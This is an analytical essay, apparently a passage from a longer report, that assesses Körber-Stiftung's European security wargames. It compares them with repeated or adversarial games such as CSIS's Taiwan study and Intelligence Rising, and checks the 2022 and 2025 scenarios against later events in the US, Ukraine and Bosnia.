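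Szatkowski and colleagues doubt that this would keep Europe out of the war. They compare the corridor to Lend-Lease, the American programme that supplied Britain and the Soviet Union before the United States entered the Second World War. The comparison is persuasive about the risk, since Russia would have good reason to attack the corridor with submarines and saboteurs. The paper's larger conclusion, that Europe would be a central pillar of a war over Taiwan, is less well supported. The American request for munitions came late in the scenario, and Europe could meet it only because the designers assumed that rearmament had greatly expanded European industry by 2029.

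The European Values Center for Security Policy (2026) later held a closed-door exercise in Seoul on simultaneous crises in East Asia and Europe, with an emphasis on economic security. The Washington Times (2026) reported gloomier results, which cast doubt on both South Korea and Europe as effective allies in a Taiwan crisis.

### Cyberattacks and arms production in the 2023 round

The 2023 round dealt directly with the industrial problem, though with the aim of supporting Ukraine. Its German, Italian, Polish and Swedish teams faced a long war, shrinking American support and growing fatigue among European voters, while Russia was ready to raise the costs further.

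All four teams wanted to keep supporting Kyiv. The Polish and Swedish teams were prepared to continue for as long as it took and felt that public opinion was behind them. The German team was firmly committed but expected that the government would have to work to keep voters on its side. The Italian team built its policy around a sceptical public and limited resources. It did not think Europe could sustain Ukraine's defence without the United States, and it was more willing than the others to support ceasefire talks, possibly with China as mediator.

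The teams also disagreed about the EU. The German, Italian and Swedish teams considered EU unity essential. The Germans and Italians would have used both incentives and pressure on governments that departed from the common position, while the Swedes relied mainly on pressure. The Polish team cared more about NATO's ability to act and was willing to go ahead with whichever countries would join.

Körber-Stiftung drew two recommendations on technology from the day. The first was closer cooperation between civilian and military authorities, and between countries, to prepare for cyber and hybrid attacks. The second was that governments should plan how to tell the public where an attack came from, what its purpose was and how they would respond. That advice follows from the scenario, because an attack that makes supporting Ukraine more expensive could turn voters against the policy, and voters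 may be less likely to blame their own government if they know who was responsible.

The organisers also wanted European states to coordinate national action in cyberspace, "including possible retaliation measures". They did not specify what kind of attack would justify retaliation or who would decide. Both are hard to settle during a crisis, because investigators may need weeks to trace an attack to a foreign government, and a country that retaliates alone may expose its neighbours to the response. The CSDS players faced the same problem when the port of Rotterdam went offline and Germany declared an emergency. Several states openly debated whether to invoke NATO's Article 5 or the EU's mutual-assistance clauses.

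The second recommendation was to invest in European arms production, jointly if possible. The organisers argued that support for Ukraine depended even more on resources than on political will. They called for new factories, trained experts, funding, better coordination of production across the continent, and partnerships outside Europe. Europe would need this production most if American help declined, but by then it would be too late to start building it. The Atlantic Corridor also depended on earlier investment, without which there would have been little to send through it.

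### Two projects outside the Policy Game

Körber-Stiftung has dealt with artificial intelligence and nuclear technology more directly in two projects that were not Policy Games, so their findings are not results of the rounds.

The first, AI Governance 2040, began as a two-day online workshop at the 2021 Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. It had over 50 participants according to Körber-Stiftung's *The Future of AI*, and 60 according to the Körber-Stiftung project page. The participants came from government, business, academia and civil society. Facilitators from the School of International Futures, an organisation that specialises in such exercises, led them through three sessions on AI in healthcare, critical infrastructure, border management, elections and autonomous weapons.

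One method was the Futures Wheel, in which participants write a possible development in the middle of a page, then add its immediate consequences around it, and then the consequences that follow from those. Participants also invented "artefacts from the future", objects or documents that might exist in a world where AI had developed in a certain way. These methods are better suited to identifying problems that might exist in twenty years than to advising a government in a crisis.

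The foundation and Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society then turned the results into a website with recommendations in four areas. They advised policymakers to use existing international forums before creating new ones, and to involve communities that have had little say so far. They also said that providers of high-risk AI systems should explain decisions in ways that suit different audiences, since a customs officer needs a different explanation from a machine-learning specialist. They argued that privacy law protects individuals but does not address harms that arise when companies combine many people's data, and recommended supporting alternatives such as data cooperatives.

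Their most practical suggestion was for governments, which buy a lot of software, to set conditions on their purchases. Canada did this in 2019 with rules that require it to publish the custom source code it acquires. Even a city council could use this approach. It would do little about autonomous weapons, though, which the workshop discussed but none of the four sets of recommendations addresses.

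The Körber Strategic Stability Initiative did cover military AI. The foundation ran it with IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. According to IFSH's *Presentation of the project results and interactive website*, experts from China, Russia, the United States and Europe met regularly over a year, and the organisers presented the results in July 2021. So Chinese experts helped discuss Chinese weapons, unlike in the Taiwan round two months earlier.

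*Towards a Common, Peaceful and Safe Future* (Fix, Heilmeier and Kühn, 2021) sets out the group's nineteen recommendations. It defines strategic stability as a situation in which nuclear-armed states have no reason to strike first, are sure that they could retaliate, and do not try to gain an advantage by enlarging or improving their arsenals. The definition also covers space, cyberspace and advanced conventional weapons.

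This leads to a different view of technology from the one in the rounds. The group worried more about how technology might start a war nobody wanted than about who supplies it. One example is entanglement, where nuclear and conventional forces depend on the same systems. If a country attacks a satellite to disrupt conventional operations, its opponent may think a nuclear strike is coming. The group found hypersonic weapons harder to judge. These weapons could strengthen stability by making retaliation more certain, but they shorten warning times and make it harder to tell what a missile is carrying or where it is going.

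The group warned that some AI systems could lower the threshold for an attack and that a technical failure could cause escalation. It recommended that states explain to one another which principles they consider acceptable for AI in weapons, either in separate talks between the United States and Russia and the United States and China, or in a larger forum. This modest proposal would not limit any weapon, but it may have been as much as experts from rival powers could support together.

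The advice on cyberattacks was more specific. It was that the five recognised nuclear powers should agree which parts of the nuclear domain are too dangerous to interfere with, and could begin with a code of conduct against cyberattacks on early-warning, command and communications systems. The European retaliation plans that the organisers recommended in 2023 would need a similar list of forbidden targets. Otherwise, a response to sabotage in a European port could reach a network that Russia also uses to control its nuclear weapons.

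## How much can one round show?

A Körber round records what a few well-informed people recommended on one day in response to one invented story. It can show how they rank their countries' interests and where allies are likely to disagree. It is weaker evidence of what their governments would do, and it cannot show how an adversary would respond or how likely the crisis is.

### What the outcome reports leave out

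The foundation plays each scenario once, with one team per country. Suppose half of the French teams it could have invited would offer to protect Eastern Europe with French nuclear weapons, and half would refuse. A single round would then be equally likely to produce either answer, and readers couldn't tell that it might have gone the other way. This is another reason not to read much into the French teams' different answers in 2019 and 2022.

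Readers also do not know who the participants were. The reports describe them as "high-level", which could mean a serving official who would help make the decision in a real crisis or a retired ambassador who would not. The difference matters most for surprising findings, such as the Polish team's readiness to take a separate deal with Trump. The foundation could probably publish how many officials, politicians and researchers sat on each team without identifying anyone.

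The organisers then decide what counts as a finding, and the words they put in quotation marks may not be a participant's own. Körber-Stiftung's web page about the 2022 round puts quotation marks around a sentence about Poland accepting the American offer, "knowing full well that this might undermine NATO". The printed report has almost the same sentence in the organisers' own summary, so it is a paraphrase, though it may well be a fair account of the team's view.

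Because the teams deliberate separately, a round mostly records opening positions. In 2022 the Polish team could accept an American guarantee before Berlin or Paris had a chance to make a better offer. The teams also do not have to reach a common decision, unlike the players in the CSDS exercise on Taiwan. The rounds may therefore exaggerate European divisions, since governments that start far apart often compromise. They could also understate those divisions, because the teams do not have to pay for the policies they recommend.

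None of the reports from 2019 to 2025 lists a Russian or Chinese team, so these rounds cannot show whether the Europeans' plans would deter Moscow or Beijing.

Fix and Giegerich call the 2019 round a "one-time simulation exercise" and value it for what it revealed about interests and preferences. The Polish finding is hard to check because the game was confidential, but it probably depended on that confidentiality. Few officials would say in public that their government might undermine NATO in return for an American guarantee.

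This is a good defence of the method, but the reports sometimes go beyond it. Körber-Stiftung writes that after an attack on Svalbard, "Europeans would mobilize their capabilities to come to the aid of Norway". This is a forecast about governments based on the advice of four small teams.

### What an active opponent adds

In December 2025, the newspaper Die Welt and military researchers at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg simulated a Russian attack on Lithuania. Nine of the 16 participants played the German government and three played the Kremlin. The other four played the NATO secretary general, the president of the European Commission, the American secretary of state and the Polish prime minister. The sides moved in parallel, and referees worked out the results from a rulebook.

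The Russian team accused Lithuania of cutting off supplies to Kaliningrad, according to Meduza's *He played Putin and broke NATO in three days* (2026). It used drones and mines to close the border between Lithuania and Poland, then sent in troops, accompanied by aid organisations and civilians. It also invited Washington to send 100 to 150 unarmed observers. The Americans refused, and the Russian team concluded that the United States was unlikely to fight. Poland mobilised but did not intervene, and within three simulated days Russian forces had captured the city of Marijampole.

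In the 2022 Körber round, the Russian side followed a script: it landed on an island, made a nuclear threat and waited. A scenario writer could have invented the offer of observers, but only a player could learn from the refusal and act on it.

Die Welt's game was also played only once, and its result depended on how well the Russian team had prepared. Alexander Gabuev, the scholar who played Putin, told Meduza that real European governments would probably have had intelligence warnings and reacted sooner. His teammates were an Austrian military expert and a former deputy head of German intelligence. So the game showed what capable people can do in Russia's position, which may differ from what the Kremlin would do.

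DGAP's *The Use of Games in Strategic Foresight* (2021) warns that adding a hostile team can also backfire, because it may strengthen what participants already believe about an enemy, and that officials who routinely do such exercises learn to steer them towards policies they already favour. Körber participants get the scenario only on the day, so they have less time to plan how to steer the exercise.

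### What repetition adds and what it costs

In autumn 2021 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran the same Taiwan crisis 20 times. In the scenario, set in 2027, a gas pipeline explosion damages a Chinese fishing vessel near Kinmen, a group of Taiwanese islands close to the Chinese coast. Chinese media blame Taiwanese separatists, and Beijing begins large military exercises.

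Only the list of options differed. In ten games, the American players could choose long-term military measures, such as a gradual increase in US forces in the region. In the other ten, they could choose only measures for the next 30 days. CSIS's *Shadow Risk* reports that half of the players with only short-term options recommended announcing American escorts for ships and aircraft bound for Kinmen. Among players with long-term options, the most common choice, at 33 per cent, was to announce a larger future presence.

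The pattern reversed when the crisis continued into a second round. Players who had put off a response now tended to send naval forces towards Kinmen. Most of those with short-term options chose a milder response than before, typically moving aircraft to existing bases such as those in Alaska and Japan. CSIS calls the danger of postponing a response "shadow risk".

A single game could not have revealed this, because a cautious American team might have had cautious members. But the experiment was still small, with only ten games in each group, so one game that went differently would shift a result by ten percentage points. All 20 games also used the same scenario, so the finding might not hold in a crisis that began with a blockade.

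Körber-Stiftung could use this design to test the French team's change of position. It would give several French teams the same crisis, but tell half that the United States had left NATO and half that it was still a member. This might take ten or twenty groups of senior French officials, each willing to give up a day.

Repetition is easier with less senior players. Intelligence Rising is a game about states and technology companies competing to develop advanced artificial intelligence. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. In the version it describes, two teams represent states and two represent companies. Each turn, the teams commit to their actions without knowing the others' choices, and a facilitator works out the consequences.

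The 2024 preprint of *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* lists twelve recurring patterns. Companies generally raced one another, and they stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Players sometimes used force over Taiwan, which could disrupt the chip supply, but such disruptions slowed AI development without stopping it.

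A pattern that recurs across dozens of games is unlikely to depend on a few unusual players. But these findings come from the recollections of three facilitators who helped develop Intelligence Rising, and there was no controlled comparison like the one at CSIS. The game is mainly for teaching, and its rules set up a race, so it is not very surprising that the players raced.

More detailed games are harder to repeat. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a simple decision game takes an hour or two, while a full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year or longer to plan.

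In *Play to prevent*, published by the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, Rautenbach (2025) argues for accepting some loss of detail in experimental wargames on how AI advice affects nuclear decisions. Researchers would simplify the rules and change one thing at a time, such as whether the players have an AI adviser. They could then run dozens or even hundreds of games. Rautenbach worries that leaders will trust AI advice too readily or have too little time to question it, and cites research in which language models tended to escalate simulated nuclear crises.

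This is a convincing way to find out whether AI advice changes how players behave. Rautenbach's further claim, that people in wargames behave much as they would in reality, is harder to accept for nuclear war. Researchers have almost nothing to check it against, and a volunteer who orders a simulated strike loses nothing. Körber-Stiftung has the opposite problem, because its participants are realistic but it runs too few games. Researchers could combine the two approaches by testing a surprising result from a Körber round on many groups of less senior players.

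### The 2022 scenario and the events of 2025

The 2022 scenario ran from January to October 2025, so the real events of that year are the natural comparison.

| Subject | In the scenario | In 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Trump wins, but many dispute the result | Trump had won, and his opponent conceded the next day | Partial hit |
| Tariffs | Trump brings back tariffs on the EU | He imposed new ones, and a July deal set a rate of 15 per cent for most EU goods | Hit |
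| China | Europeans must join harsh US sanctions | Trump urged the EU to put steep tariffs on China, mainly because it bought Russian oil | Partial hit |
| Arms for Ukraine | Trump wants to stop supplies, and Kyiv runs short | Washington suspended aid for about a week in March, then sold arms for Ukraine that other allies paid for | Partial hit |
| Sanctions on Russia | Trump wants to lift them | Washington discussed relief as part of a peace deal, but in October imposed sanctions on the oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil | Mostly a miss |
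| Troops in Eastern Europe | Trump withdraws all those who arrived after February 2014 | The Pentagon reduced its force in Romania but kept troops in Poland | Mostly a miss |
| Natural gas | The United States exports less to Europe | The EU promised to buy much more American energy | Miss |
| Arctic | Russia lands on Bear Island | There was no landing | Miss |

The scenario was most accurate about Trump's general approach to Europe and least accurate about the events that made it a military crisis. Most of what it got right was fairly easy to predict. Trump had already put tariffs on European steel, held up military aid to Ukraine and ordered troops out of Germany in his first term. Anyone who assumed in 2022 that a second term would resemble the first would have done about as well.

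The scenario writers did not foresee that an American president might threaten an ally's territory. The 2022 teams had planned for a different problem, an American government that would not defend a Nordic country's Arctic islands. *The European Union in an Illiberal World* recounts that in January 2026 Trump insisted that Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, become part of the United States, though he later ruled out taking it by force. An op-ed in The Parliament Magazine urged the European Commission to freeze work on the tariff agreement until the intimidation stopped.

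Even a perfect scenario would not have shown that the teams were right about Europe's reaction. Their advice depended on the whole sequence of events, and the most important ones never happened. Trump did not offer Poland a bilateral guarantee on the scenario's terms, so nobody knows whether Poland would have accepted it, and nobody had to retake Bear Island.

The teams' advice on trade and arms can be partly compared with what governments later did, and it does not match especially well. The German team had recommended tit-for-tat bargaining with Washington, but the EU prepared retaliatory tariffs and then suspended them after the July deal. The teams' recommendations do not include paying for American weapons for Ukraine, which became a central part of Europe's response. This does not prove the teams wrong, since governments often ignore advice. The organisers could make the teams' judgement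 testable by privately asking each participant how likely their government would be to follow the team's recommendations, and publishing the averages.

### The 2025 round and Bosnia since then

The most recent round was about what Europeans should do if war returned to Bosnia and Herzegovina. The 1995 Dayton Agreement ended a war that had killed more than 100,000 people. It left the country with two largely self-governing parts, the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina and the mainly Serb Republika Srpska. An international High Representative oversees the agreement and can use the "Bonn Powers" to dismiss officials and impose laws. The EU has a military force in the country, EUFOR Althea.

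The French, German, Turkish and British teams met in June 2025. Körber-Stiftung concluded from their discussions that secession by Republika Srpska could cause ethnic violence, destabilise the region and give Russia more influence. The organisers thought the EU, Britain and Türkiye had similar enough interests to coordinate deterrence and diplomacy. They considered Türkiye indispensable because it opposes secession, contributes to EUFOR and has ties across ethnic groups.

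They recommended a larger EUFOR with a more forceful mandate, so it could secure borders, protect civilians and stop arms shipments. If EU members could not agree, smaller coalitions should act instead, such as the E3 (France, Germany and Britain) or the Quint, which adds Italy and the United States. Europeans should uphold the Dayton Agreement but prepare alternatives, and cut funds to those who obstruct the state. The organisers also wanted Albania and Montenegro to join the EU by 2030 if they qualified, to show that membership was still realistic.

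The report gives no separate accounts of the teams' positions, so it is less useful than its predecessors for seeing where allies disagree. For example, the organisers want to use Türkiye's connections to Moscow, but readers cannot tell whether the Turkish team liked the idea. There was no Bosnian, Serbian or Croatian team, although the organisers insist that peace must come from within Bosnia. They even refer to the country's three constituent entities, when it has two entities and three constituent peoples.

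War has not returned to Bosnia. In 2025 a court barred the Bosnian Serb leader Milorad Dodik from public office for defying the High Representative. He kept much of his influence, and the Trump administration lifted American sanctions on him. According to *Bosnia and Herzegovina in limbo*, a commentary from the Warsaw research centre OSW, Hungary and Croatia had used their vetoes to shield him from EU sanctions. OSW considered secession or armed conflict unlikely but saw a growing risk of incidents that politicians could exploit.

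Bosnia held peaceful elections on 4 October 2026. Federalna's *Sjednica Vijeća sigurnosti UN-a* (2026) reports that Britain's ambassador to the United Nations welcomed this but said that obstruction of state institutions continued. Glas Slavonije's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR* (2026) reports that the High Representative, Christian Schmidt, had resigned in June under pressure from the Trump administration, and that an American diplomat, Louis Crishock, was doing the job temporarily.

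On 30 October the Security Council unanimously renewed EUFOR's authorisation for another 12 months. The day before, a helicopter crash near Brčko had killed four Italians serving with the mission. Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews authorization of EU-led stabilization force* (2026) describes an extension, with no sign of the more forceful mandate the organisers wanted. The recommendations do not mention that Russia could veto such a mandate.

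The vetoes over Dodik support the advice to act through coalitions, though they were a familiar problem before the round. Washington's change of policy makes the Quint a less promising coalition. The organisers' most accurate judgement has been their warning that the United States might follow a separate course in Bosnia. The absence of war does not count against the round, because a scenario can be worth discussing even if it is unlikely.

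### Has a round changed policy?

There is no public evidence that any round changed a government's policy. The clearest sign of parliamentary attention is a reading list for members and staff of the European Parliament. Grajewski (2020), in *Future of European Security and Defence Policy*, includes the report on the 2019 round among about 70 think-tank publications, without discussing its findings. Much of the other publicity came from people who had worked on the rounds. In 2022, for example, the Atlantic Council interviewed Liana Fix and Damir Marusic about their own report in *What is in store for the transatlantic relationship in 2024?*

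European governments began nuclear talks with France and Britain after the organisers recommended them in 2024, but the timing is weak evidence that the recommendation had an effect. Macron had offered European partners a dialogue on French deterrence in 2020, and Trump's return gave them a much stronger reason to accept than a foundation's report could. Some influence may also go unrecorded, because participants who take an idea back to a ministry don't need to say where it came from.

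A single game can affect policy through the people who play it. Proud Prophet, an American wargame from 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that shocked the participants. Rautenbach credits the game with helping to turn US policy away from the belief that nuclear escalation could be controlled.
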